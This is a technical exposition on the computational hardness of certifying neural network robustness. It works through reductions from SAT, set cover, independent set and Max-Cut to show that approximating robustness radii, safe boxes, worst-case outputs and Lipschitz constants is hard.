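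Give each variable a one input u_a, and let x be the all-zeros input. If a has weight w_a, the literal a gets the value u_a − w_a, and "not a" gets w_a − u_a. Replace every "or" in the formula by a maximum and every "and" by a minimum. The output is positive exactly when the literals with positive values satisfy the formula. Making a true costs more than w_a in ℓ1 distance, while making it false costs nothing, so the radius is the smallest total weight of any satisfying assignment. (If the all-false assignment satisfies the formula, it is already the best solution and we don't need a network.)

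For example, let a have weight 3 and b weight 5, and take the formula (a or b) and (not a or b). Raising only u_a above 3 makes the first clause true but the second false. Both clauses are true only when u_b exceeds 5, so the radius is 5. We can convert any adversarial example into a satisfying assignment by checking which inputs exceed their thresholds, and the assignment's approximation factor is no worse than the example's.

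So the minimum-distortion problem is APX-hard but not APX-complete, since it has no constant-factor algorithm unless P = NP. Researchers also use "APX-hard" loosely to mean that a problem has no PTAS unless P = NP, and in that sense both problems are APX-hard.

Losing completeness matters little if the aim is to rule out algorithms. Trevisan notes that before the PCP theorem, much research on approximation dealt with complete problems and reductions between them. The theorem then let researchers prove that a problem is hard to approximate without showing that it is complete for any class.

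### Why gap reductions still work

A gap reduction needs only bounds on the optimum. Since the minimum-distortion and maximum-radius problems have the same optimum, a gap reduction to one is also a gap reduction to the other. The logarithmic factor from set cover and the exponential factors from 3-SAT therefore apply to both.

In the gap problem defined by Weng and colleagues, either some point within distance r is an adversarial example, or no point within distance αr is one, where α > 1 is the approximation factor. The problem is NP-hard if the first case counts as yes and coNP-hard if the second does. Flipping the output of an algorithm for one version gives an algorithm for the other, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would prove P = NP.

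Flipping the direction of a reduction causes problems, even though flipping an algorithm's output is harmless. Max-3SAT and the maximum-radius problem are both maximisation problems, but a large optimum in Max-3SAT means that some assignment satisfies many clauses, while a large radius means that there is no adversarial example nearby. A reduction that sends formulas with a large optimum to networks with a large radius would therefore have to turn the existence of an assignment into the absence of an adversarial example.

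Suppose a polynomial-time reduction sent every satisfiable formula to a network with a radius of at least 2, and every unsatisfiable one to a network with a radius of at most 1. We could then prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by translating it into a network and exhibiting an adversarial example at distance 1.5. This proof could be checked in polynomial time, so NP would equal coNP. The same would happen with any other pair of thresholds. All the reductions in the previous sections therefore send satisfiable formulas to networks with a small radius. Set cover fits this pattern without reversal, because we can prove that a small cover exists by exhibiting it, just as we can prove that a radius is small by exhibiting an adversarial example.

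(Some robustness questions combine both kinds of statement, such as whether there is a change to the input that no defence can detect. These can be harder still, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) describes a defence for which finding a successful attack is hard for Σ₂ᴾ, the class one level above NP.)

### Rescaling a lower bound into an upper bound

If a certified radius is within a factor c of the robustness radius, multiplying it by c, as in the set-cover reduction, gives an upper bound within the same factor. Dividing such an upper bound by c gives a lower bound within that factor, so Weng and colleagues conclude that lower and upper bounds are equally hard to approximate.

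The rescaled number is a correct upper bound on the radius, but it doesn't solve either the maximum-radius or the minimum-distortion problem. Suppose a verifier always certifies at least half the radius, and it certifies 0.8 for the three-set network with radius 4/3. Doubling gives 1.6, which doesn't solve the maximum-radius problem because it is above 4/3 and therefore not a safe radius. It doesn't solve the minimum-distortion problem either, because that requires finding an adversarial example, and we know only that the ball of radius 1.6 contains one.

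In the other direction, suppose that an attack always finds an adversarial example at most twice as far away as the nearest one, and that it returns (1, 1, 0) at distance 2. Halving that distance gives 1, which is a safe radius. But neither the point nor the number 1 proves that the radius is safe. We would have to rely on the theorem that guarantees the attack's factor of 2.

Without such a theorem, rescaling the distance an attack reports does not guarantee a safe radius. The network described earlier has two adversarial regions, one at distance 1 and a closer one that exists only if a formula is satisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, the ℓ∞ radius may be 2⁻²⁰, but an attack that finds only the farther region will report a distance of 1. Dividing that by 2, or even by 1,000, still gives an unsafe radius.

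### When both sides of a gap have short proofs

Wider gaps are usually harder to prove NP-hard, and there is a general limit on how wide an NP-hard gap can be. Suppose that whenever the optimum is at most a, there is a short proof that it is below b, and whenever it is at least b, there is a short proof that it is above a. If 3-SAT reduced to this gap problem, one could prove that any unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable by translating it into an instance of the gap problem and giving the short proof that the optimum is not on the side that satisfiable formulas map to. So the gap problem can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

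The best-known examples come from lattices. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the shortest-vector problem is to find its shortest nonzero member. This vector may be hard to spot, as in Trevisan's example of the lattice generated by (3, 4) and (4, 5), which contains 4 · (3, 4) − 3 · (4, 5) = (0, 1).

A short vector is a proof that the lattice contains one. Proving that all nonzero vectors are long is harder, but Trevisan reports a result of Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev that short proofs of this exist in n dimensions if we only need to distinguish lengths that differ by a factor of order √n. Approximating the shortest vector within such a factor therefore can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The best polynomial-time algorithms in Trevisan's survey guarantee only a nearly exponential factor, so a problem can have no known good algorithm even when we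 have strong reasons to think that it isn't NP-hard.

Set cover also has short proofs of upper and lower bounds on k. Any cover gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, we can give each element a weight so that no set has a total weight above 1. Each set in a cover then accounts for a weight of at most 1, so the number of sets is at least the total weight of all the elements. In the three-set example, each element can have weight ½, for a total of 1.5, which proves that one set isn't enough.

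In the example with 1,023 elements and 1,023 sets, each set contains 512 elements. Weights of 1/512 add up to just under 2, which proves only that k is at least 2, while the true value is 10. But the best weights always give a total within a factor of 1 + ln s of the true value, where s is the size of the largest set. This is the same factor that the greedy algorithm guarantees. When the gap is larger than this factor, both sides have short proofs. The logarithmic hardness result for set cover nearly reaches this factor.

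An adversarial example is a short proof that the robustness radius of a general ReLU network is small. If every large radius also had a short proof that it is at least moderately large, the hardness results could not hold beyond some approximation factor. They hold even for exponential factors, so such proofs can't always exist unless NP = coNP.

The network with two adversarial regions has an ℓ∞ radius of either 1 or at most ε. A proof that some radius above ε is safe also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. So unless NP = coNP, for any proof system and any polynomial limit on proof length, some of these networks have a radius of 1 but no proof within that limit that certifies a radius above ε. With ε = 2⁻²⁰, the radius certified for those networks is less than a millionth of the true one.

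This also limits an obvious repair of the maximum-radius problem, which is to define a solution as a safe radius together with a short proof of safety in some fixed format. Solutions would then be easy to check, and the problem would be in NPO. The proof could, for example, use a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of possible outputs with a larger convex set that is easier to handle. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) explains that a certificate for the larger set is also valid for the true set, but that the method may fail to certify a robust network. The repaired problem is therefore to find the largest radius that the chosen format can certify, which may be far below the robustness radius.

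### The largest safe box

An L-reduction can work for safe regions that take more than one number to describe, such as a box with its own lower and upper limit for each input coordinate. A box can extend far along coordinates where the network is robust and stay narrow along the others, while an ℓ∞ ball extends equally along every coordinate.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen explain in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* why boxes are harder to optimise than ℓ∞ balls. A ball is given by one number, its radius, so a binary search with a verifier can find the largest safe one. For a network with d inputs, a box is given by 2d numbers, and each candidate box needs its own call to the verifier.

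For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with the value 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, about eight verifier calls are enough to find the largest safe ball with a whole-number radius. But a box has 129 possible lower limits and 128 possible upper limits for each of the 784 pixels, so the number of possible boxes has more than 3,300 digits.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen use gradients to decide which boxes to try. On a dataset with only two inputs, where they could find the best boxes by a grid search, the average diameter of their boxes was 93% of the optimum, while earlier methods reached at most 26%.

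Checking whether a box is safe is coNP-complete in general, so this problem isn't in NPO either unless P = NP. We can still read solutions to other problems off a safe box. Take a graph with one input per vertex, let every input lie between 0 and 1, and let x be the all-zeros input. Define

F(u) = max over all edges (i, j) of min(uᵢ, uⱼ) − ½

This is positive when both ends of some edge have inputs above ½. An upper limit bᵢ for each input defines a box that contains x. The box is safe exactly when no edge has both limits above ½, so the vertices of a safe box with limits above ½ form an independent set.

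For example, let the graph be a path with vertices 1, 2 and 3. The upper limits (1, ½, 1) give a safe box, from which we read the independent set {1, 3}. The limits (½, 1, ½) give another safe box and the independent set {2}. Neither box can grow in any direction without including an adversarial example. The largest safe ℓ∞ ball, restricted to the permitted inputs, has the limits (½, ½, ½) and gives no information about the graph.

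If we measure a box by the sum of its side lengths, the best box for a graph with n vertices has size (n + s)/2, where s is the size of the largest independent set. When each vertex has at most three edges, s is at least n/4, so the optimum is at most 5s/2. A box that falls short of the optimum by d gives an independent set that falls short of s by at most 2d. This is an L-reduction with α = 5/2 and β = 2. It works because a box has enough coordinates to encode an independent set.

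The reduction also shows that finding the best box can be NP-hard even when checking a box is easy. Raising an input never lowers F, so running the network once at the corner with the highest inputs shows whether a box is safe. Measuring boxes by volume magnifies small mistakes. The best box has volume 2^(s − n), so an independent set ten vertices smaller than the largest gives a box with 1/1,024 of that volume.

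Two 2026 papers by Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues study this problem for general networks. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* proves strong intractability results for optimising over safe boxes, although a logarithmic algorithm suffices for ℓ∞ balls. *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* proves that algorithms based on verifier calls can't find the safe box of largest volume in reasonable time, even if we ignore the time the calls take. It proposes a different measure, the apothem, named after the distance from a polygon's centre to its sides. Its algorithm finds the best box by this measure with a number of verifier calls proportional to the diameter of the input domain.

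The first of these papers also considers the opposite kind of box, which contains every input with the same label as x. The intersection of two such boxes is another such box, so there is a single smallest one. We can find each of its sides separately by binary search, using a polynomial number of verifier calls in total. Two safe boxes, however, don't always fit inside a larger safe box. In the path example, the smallest box that contains both safe boxes has the limits (1, 1, 1) and isn't safe.

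### Shortest proofs, where solutions may be too long

A problem can also fall outside NPO because its solutions are too long. In *Minimum Propositional Proof Length is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate*, Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues study the problem of finding the shortest proof that a logical formula is always true, or equivalently the shortest refutation of an unsatisfiable formula. Such a proof is easy to check. But unless NP = coNP, some formulas have no proof of polynomial length, so a polynomial-time algorithm couldn't write one down.

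They consider three ways around this:

- The algorithm's running time may be polynomial in the length of the shortest proof, which may be much longer than the formula.
- The instance may include a proof, and the task is to find a shorter one.
- The algorithm may return only the length of a short proof, in time polynomial in the length of the formula.

With the first approach, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP. This result holds for several standard proof systems, and also for the second approach. The reduction starts from a generalisation of set cover, in which the task is to satisfy a formula without negations by setting as few variables as possible to true.

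The third approach is closest to a verifier that returns a radius without an adversarial example. To test whether a formula ψ is satisfiable, Alekhnovich and colleagues join it by "and" to another formula η, which has its own variables. They choose an unsatisfiable η whose shortest refutation is far longer than that of any unsatisfiable formula of ψ's length. If ψ is unsatisfiable, we can refute the combined formula with a comparatively short refutation of ψ alone. If ψ is satisfiable, we have to refute η. Even a rough estimate of the length of the combined formula's shortest refutation is therefore enough to determine whether ψ is satisfiable, although the algorithm never produces a refutation.

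The formula η has the same role as the adversarial region at distance 1 in the network with two regions. Each guarantees a solution, which keeps the optimum finite, but the value of that solution is so large that we can use an estimate of the optimum to tell whether a smaller one exists. The proof-length result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because nobody knows how to construct a suitable η efficiently for every proof system. Alekhnovich and colleagues assume instead that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits, which is enough because a circuit can have η built in. For the radius, P ≠ NP is enough, because we can write down the second region explicitly as u₁ > 1.

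## Hardness of approximating worst-case outputs and Lipschitz constants

Few verifiers compute the robustness radius directly. Most fix a ball around x and bound the worst-case output, the largest value of F in the ball. If the bound is at most 0, the ball is safe. Others bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, and derive a safe radius from that bound. Both quantities are hard to approximate, but their hardness doesn't necessarily carry over to the radius.

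### From the worst-case output to the radius

Let W(r) be the largest value of F on the ball of radius r around x. W never decreases as r grows, and the robustness radius is the value of r at which W rises above 0. An algorithm that computed W exactly would therefore let us find the robustness radius by bisection.

A verifier usually has only an upper bound on W, and the accuracy of that bound doesn't determine the accuracy of the certified radius. For the network F = max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₂) − 2 from the first section, starting from the origin in the ℓ∞ norm, W(r) = 3r − 2. If the bound is always 0.3 too high, it reaches 0 at r ≈ 0.567 instead of 0.667, so the certified radius is 15% too small. If W rose only a hundredth as steeply near its zero, the same error would make the certified radius too small by 10 instead of 0.1.

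An estimate within any finite factor of W must be 0 when W is 0 and positive when W is positive, so it already answers the safety question. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* uses this argument to rule out every finite approximation factor for the largest output. To see how large the absolute error must be, we need a network whose largest output we know exactly.

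### Four hidden units per clause

Soltanalian builds such a network from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. Each variable has one input z between 0 and 1, and each literal has a value ℓ, which is z for a variable and 1 − z for its negation. Every clause gets four hidden units, all in a single layer:

- Three of them compute max(0, ℓ − ½), one for each literal, with output weight 2/3.
- The fourth computes max(0, (s − 1)/3), where s is the sum of the clause's three literal values, with output weight −1.

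The output g is the weighted sum of all these units. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and a clause has t true literals. Its literal units contribute t/3, and the fourth unit subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1. The clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

An adversary may also choose fractions. Let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The weighted output of a literal unit is then (ℓ − δ)/3. (If ℓ is at least ½, then δ = 1 − ℓ and the unit gives (2ℓ − 1)/3. If ℓ is smaller, then δ = ℓ and the unit gives 0.) Adding up the four units, and writing D for the sum of the three distances δ, we find that the clause contributes

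(min(s, 1) − D)/3

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going to 1. If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the clause contributed at most 1/3 before rounding, because min(s, 1) is at most 1 and D is at least 0. If the rounded assignment makes it false, every literal had a value of at most ½, so ℓ = δ for all three. Then s = D, and the clause contributed at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the largest output on the box is

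(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied. Soltanalian proves the same formula by summing over all the clauses at once.

In the earlier example with eight clauses on three variables, every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the largest output is 7/3. If we replace the clause (a or b or c) with a second copy of (not a or not b or not c), setting all three variables to false satisfies all eight clauses, and the largest output is 8/3.

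| Input | Output, eight different clauses | Output, one clause replaced |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.633 | 1.867 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 2.333 | 2.667 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.333 | 2 |

For long formulas, Håstad's 7/8 gap makes the largest output m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most about 7m/24 otherwise. The ratio is 8/7, but we can change it by adding a constant to the output. Subtracting 0.3m makes the largest output m/30 for satisfiable formulas and negative for the others, so no finite approximation factor is achievable.

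The gap is more informative as a fraction of the output range. On the box, g lies between −m/6, its value at the centre, and m/3, so the gap of m/24 is one twelfth of the range. An estimate that was always within 4% of the range would fall on the correct side of the gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that accuracy, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Why small noise in the weights leaves verification hard

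Soltanalian's theorem about noise, described earlier, depends on how this gap grows. An adversary first chooses a network. The model then adds the noise, with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, clips the results to [−2, 2], and rounds them to a fixed binary precision.

All inputs lie between 0 and 1, so changing one weight or bias of a hidden unit by e changes that unit's output by at most e. Output weights are at most 2 after clipping, so the network's output changes by at most 2e. Changing an output weight by e has a smaller effect, because no hidden unit's output exceeds 2/3 before the noise is added. If every parameter changed by e, the network's output would change by at most about 22e per clause. Gaussian noise changes a parameter by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so it changes the network's output by at most about 0.009 per clause on average.

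In Soltanalian's reduction, the largest output is always at least 1/60 per clause away from the threshold. With 600 clauses, the noise would have to move the output by at least 10 to change the answer, but the limits on how far it can move the output add up to only about 5.2 on average. A total far above this average is very unlikely because the total is a sum of thousands of independent terms.

A reduction whose no-instances had only one false clause would fail under this noise, because the distance to the threshold would stay at 1/6 while the number of noisy parameters grew. Soltanalian tests networks made of 1 to 128 blocks of eight clauses, measuring how much noise the limits above can tolerate in half of the random trials. The tolerable noise stays near 0.0011 when every block has a false clause, but when only one block does, it falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as blocks are added.

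The proof turns an exact verifier with polynomial expected running time into a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, the algorithm builds the formula's network, adds the noise, and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The answer could be wrong because the noise moves the largest output across the threshold, the verifier runs out of time, or a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise. The probability of an error from any of these causes is about 2%.

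The theorem therefore assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of questions that randomised algorithms can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, though most complexity theorists believe it too. The theorem is about the worst base network, so it doesn't imply that trained networks are hard to verify. Soltanalian notes that it also doesn't rule out fast algorithms for monotone networks, networks with a fixed number of inputs, or networks where only a few units can switch between active and inactive.

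### Why a gap in output is not a gap in radius

We can turn the clause network into a classifier and calculate its robustness radius. Take the earlier example with 600 clauses, where the maximum of the output g over the box is either 200 or at most 180. Let F = g − 190, and measure the radius from the centre of the box in the ℓ∞ norm.

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable. Within distance ρ of the centre, where ρ is at most ½, every input is at least ½ − ρ away from both 0 and 1. A clause therefore contributes at most (1 − 3(½ − ρ))/3 = ρ − 1/6. If we move straight towards a satisfying corner, every clause contributes exactly this much, so g = 600(ρ − 1/6). g passes 190 at ρ = 29/60, so the radius is about 0.483.

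If every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, the whole box is safe and the radius is at least 0.5. But the outputs of the literal units keep growing outside the box. If we continue past a corner to distance ρ from the centre, every clause that is true at that corner contributes at least 2ρ/3. Some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses, here 525, so g is at least 350ρ in the direction of that assignment's corner and passes 190 by ρ ≈ 0.543.

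The two possible radii therefore differ by a factor of between 1.03 and 1.12. Knowing the radius to within 1% is still enough to tell the formulas apart, but we can't use this network to rule out an approximation factor of, say, 1.2. Making the output gap larger doesn't help, because multiplying F by 1,000 increases the gap from 20 to 20,000 without changing the radius.

To get a wide gap in the radius, we have to control where F becomes positive. For unsatisfiable formulas, F must stay negative well beyond the ball, and for satisfiable ones it must become positive close to x. We can meet the first requirement by clipping every input to the box with max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) before the network uses it. Outside the box, the network then only repeats values it takes inside, so the radius is infinite whenever the box is safe.

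Wurm uses the same device in his 2024 paper for ℓ1 balls, whose sides are not parallel to the axes. His map takes the coordinates in order and reduces each one, if necessary, to what remains of the total after the earlier ones. With a total of 1, the change (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0). Changes already inside the ball stay as they are. Placing this map in front of a network reduces the safety question for ℓ1 balls to the same question for any other ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, because the larger ball then produces no outputs that the ℓ1 ball doesn't.

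With clipping alone, the satisfiable radius is still 0.483. The network with two adversarial regions reduces it to ε, because an adversary only has to move each literal slightly above 0 to satisfy a clause.

### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

F has to rise by the margin γ = −F(x) to change the label, so if L is a Lipschitz constant of F, the robustness radius is at least γ/L.

For a ReLU network, L is the steepest slope of any linear piece, and the norm determines how we measure steepness. In the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate can change by the full amount at once, so we add the absolute slopes of all the coordinates. In the ℓ2 norm, we take the Euclidean length of the vector of slopes, and in the ℓ1 norm, we take the largest absolute slope.

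In the network F = max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₂) − 2, the steepest piece has slopes 1 and 2, so L is 3 for ℓ∞, √5 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ1. The margin at the origin is 2, which gives safe radii of 2/3, 2/√5 and 1, and these equal the robustness radii. At (−1, −1) the margin is also 2, so the ℓ∞ bound is again 2/3, but the true radius is 5/3. The bound is too small there because it is computed as if F rose at its steepest rate from the start, while F is flat for the first part of the way to the border.

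A verifier that has only an upper bound on L certifies an even smaller radius. If the bound is c times too high, the certified radius is c times smaller. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms, since each layer stretches distances by at most its norm and ReLU units never stretch them. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, tested this bound on small networks with two inputs, where a grid search gives a good approximation of the true constant. For a network with ten layers, the grid search gave 17.1 and the product was 19,248. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is then 0.00005 instead of 0.058.

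The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Inactive units prevent this by setting some coordinates to 0. Scaman and Virmaux show that if the directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, each ReLU layer makes the product too high by another factor of about π. A network with five weight layers has four ReLU layers between them, so the product is about 100 times too high.

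*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) measures such errors exactly, using a solver that finds the true constant for small networks. It compares the solver with faster methods on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens and on networks trained on synthetic data. The table gives some of the results, along with the share of the certified radius that remains when each bound replaces the exact constant.

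| Upper bound | Overestimate, digits | Radius left | Overestimate, synthetic data | Radius left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation of the exact solver | 39% | 72% | 362% | 22% |
| FastLip, by Weng and colleagues | 63% | 61% | 388% | 20% |
| Product of layer norms | 213% | 32% | 997% | 9% |

On the digit networks, the exact solver took 69 seconds on average, and FastLip took 0.002. These networks have only 60 hidden units.

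Jordan and Dimakis measure slopes only inside a ball of radius R around x, which can give a smaller constant. The safe radius is then the smaller of R and γ divided by this local constant. At (−1, −1) in the example, the ball of radius 1 contains only flat pieces, so the local constant is 0 and the whole ball is safe.

### Subset sums and cuts

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant exactly, even with one hidden layer. Their networks essentially have the form

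f(x) = max(0, a₁·x) + … + max(0, aₙ·x)

where a₁, …, aₙ are vectors of weights. On any linear piece, the vector of slopes is the sum of the vectors aᵢ of the active units. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs somewhere. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector we can get by adding up some of the aᵢ. Finding it is a matter of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard.

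All the output weights here are 1, so f is convex, and linear programming can find its minimum in polynomial time. Finding its steepest slope is still hard. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the exact question remains NP-complete for such networks even when all the weights are integers and each hidden unit has at most nine nonzero weights.

With suitable vectors, the same kind of network can be used to prove that approximation is hard. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, study controllers that repeatedly solve a quadratic program that depends on the current state. The solution is a piecewise linear function of the state. They start from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the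 groups, and construct a quadratic program whose solution is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with several outputs. A version with a single output illustrates the idea.

Give every edge one input and every vertex one hidden unit. An edge's input enters the unit at one of its ends with weight 1 and the unit at the other end with weight −1, and the output is the sum of all the units. Now look at the slope of the output in one edge's input:

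- If the units at both ends are active, the slopes cancel and the total is 0.
- If neither is active, it is also 0.
- If exactly one is active, it is 1 or −1.

The nonzero slopes therefore belong to the edges between active and inactive vertices. In a connected graph, every division of the vertices into two nonempty groups occurs for some input, because the weighted sums that enter the units can take any values that add up to 0.

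In the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant is the sum of the absolute slopes, so it equals the size of the largest cut. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of that size. For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so the constants are 2 and √2. In the ℓ1 norm, the constant is the largest single absolute slope, which is always 1, so the reduction gives no hardness result.

Håstad proved that Max-Cut is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 17/16. This rules out factors below 17/16 (about 1.06) for the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant and below √(17/16) (about 1.03) for the ℓ2 constant. Li and colleagues state the ℓ2 factor. To give their quadratic program a unique solution, they add a perturbation to the output weights that is small enough to preserve the gap.

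Li and colleagues call the problem APX-hard in the loose sense described earlier. In the ℓ∞ norm, their construction is also an L-reduction from Max-Cut when the problem is to find an input where the network is steepest. The units active at any such input determine a cut whose size equals the steepness there, so the reduction has α = β = 1.

### Jordan and Dimakis's reduction from independent set

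Factors of 1.03 or 1.06 would make little difference in practice, but Jordan and Dimakis had already ruled out much larger ones in 2020 for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, using networks with two hidden layers. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, one of the hardest known to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of n^(1 − c) on graphs with n vertices, for any constant c > 0.

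The network has one input xᵢ for each vertex and begins by clipping it to the range from −1 to 1:

ψ(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1

An input near 1 means that the vertex is in the set, and an input near −1 means that it is not. The second layer has one unit for each vertex. If vertex i has dᵢ neighbours, its unit receives

Iᵢ = ψ(xᵢ) − (sum of ψ(xⱼ) over the neighbours j) − (dᵢ + 1 − ε)

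for a small ε, and the output is the sum of max(0, Iᵢ)/(dᵢ + 1) over all vertices.

The first two parts of Iᵢ consist of dᵢ + 1 terms, each at most 1, so Iᵢ is positive only if every term is above 1 − ε. Vertex i then has an input near 1, and all its neighbours have inputs near −1. Two neighbouring vertices therefore can't both have active units, so the vertices with active units always form an independent set.

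An active unit has a slope of 1 or −1 in each of its dᵢ + 1 inputs, so dividing by dᵢ + 1 makes the absolute slopes add up to 1. Slopes from different units never cancel, because an input near 1 receives only positive slopes and an input near −1 receives only negative ones. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant therefore equals the size of the largest independent set.

For a path with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and ε = 0.2, the input (0.95, −0.95, 0.95) activates units 1 and 3, which each receive 0.95 + 0.95 − 1.8 = 0.1, but not unit 2. The slopes of the output are ½, −1 and ½, and their absolute values add up to 2, the size of the independent set {1, 3}. At (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95), only unit 2 is active, and the slopes are −⅓, ⅓ and −⅓, whose absolute values add up to 1.

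For the ℓ1 norm, only the largest single slope matters, so Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds into every unit of the second layer. They choose its weights so that each active unit adds the same amount to the slope in this input, making that slope proportional to the number of active units.

The reduction is strict for the problem in which a solution is an input and its score is the network's steepness there. At any input where the network has a well-defined slope, the active units give an independent set at least as large as the sum of the absolute slopes, so the approximation factor never gets worse. Verifiers need an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and Jordan and Dimakis pose this as a separate problem, in which a solution is a number L at least as large as the true constant and the goal is to minimise L. As with the safe radius, checking such a solution is coNP-complete,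 and the gap applies to both problems because they have the same optimum.

For networks with n inputs, Jordan and Dimakis rule out approximation within a factor of n^(1 − c) for every c > 0. The Lipschitz constants of these networks always lie between 1 and n, so one can achieve a factor of n without looking at the network, and the theorem leaves almost no room for improvement. Jordan and Dimakis also say that the factor holds when n is the length of the network's description. That claim is too strong, because the number of weights grows with the number of edges, e, in the underlying graph, and a greedy algorithm finds an independent set within a factor of 1 + 2e/n. The smaller of n and 1 + 2e/n is at most √(n + 2e), so the reduction can't prove hardness for factors above about the square root of the description's length.

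Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, repeats this assumption. The refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't affect the theorem, because the hardness result for independent set that Jordan and Dimakis cite, by David Zuckerman, assumes only P ≠ NP. *Parameterized Hardness* notes that no finite approximation factor is achievable for networks with two hidden layers if the network may be constant, and so have a Lipschitz constant of 0.

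### One input is enough

In the reductions from Max-Cut and independent set, the number of inputs grows with the graph. Li and colleagues also give a proof for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1. It starts from Max-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-literal clauses as possible.

The proof relies on a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU units can compute it:

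T(x) = max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1)

Applying T twice gives two tents side by side, and applying it n times gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ tents. With n variables, Li and colleagues divide the interval into 2ⁿ equal parts, one for each assignment. They compose tents this way to build a signal for each variable. The signal is a tent of height 1 on each part where the variable is true, and 0 on all other parts. Each tent rises from 0 to 1 within half a part, so its slope is 2ⁿ⁺¹. A second signal represents the variable's negation and has tents on exactly the remaining parts.

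The value of a clause is the maximum of its two literals' signals. On each part, this value is again either a tent of height 1 or zero throughout, depending on whether the part's assignment satisfies the clause. The output is the sum of the clause values, so on a part whose assignment satisfies q clauses it is a tent of height q with slopes ±q · 2ⁿ⁺¹. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

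For example, with the clauses (a or b), (not a or b) and (a or not b), setting both variables to true satisfies all three, and every other assignment satisfies two. The network has four tents on the interval from 0 to 1. Three have height 2 and slope 16, and one has height 3 and slope 24, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 24.

Max-2SAT is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 22/21, or about 1.05, so the same holds for the Lipschitz constant. Although the constant is exponentially large, the network's depth is only proportional to n, its width is proportional to n plus the number of clauses, and its weights and biases are all 0, ±1 or ±2. The network's largest output on the interval equals the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once, so the worst-case output is also NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 22/21.

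### Steep networks with a large radius

The Lipschitz constant bounds the radius from only one side. Consider a network with a single input,

F(u) = max(−1 − 1,000,000·|u|, |u| − 10)

and let x = 0. F is −1 at x, falls to about −10 within nine millionths of a unit, and then rises slowly until it reaches 0 at a distance of 10. The Lipschitz constant is one million, so the margin bound certifies a radius of one millionth, and the true radius is 10. A local constant is no better, because the steep part begins at x. But F slopes down there, and only an upward slope can lead to an adversarial example.

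So the Lipschitz constant can be hard to approximate even when the radius is obvious. Take the network h that Jordan and Dimakis build from a graph, add an input u, and let

F(x, u) = max(−1 − h(x), u − 1)

h is never negative, so F is positive exactly when u is above 1. Starting from the point where all inputs are 0, the radius is 1 in every norm, whatever the graph is. When u is very negative, F equals −1 − h(x) and is as steep as h. Its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore still the size of the largest independent set, which is hard to approximate within n^(1 − c).

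Convex networks are a less artificial example. Suppose an input gets the rival label when f(y) = max(0, a₁·y) + … + max(0, aₙ·y) is below b. We can find the nearest such input by replacing each unit with a variable tᵢ that is at least 0 and at least aᵢ·y, and requiring the variables to add up to less than b. These conditions are all linear, so linear programming gives the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius in polynomial time. But the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the same network is NP-hard to compute, and even to approximate within 3% when the vectors aᵢ come from Max-Cut.

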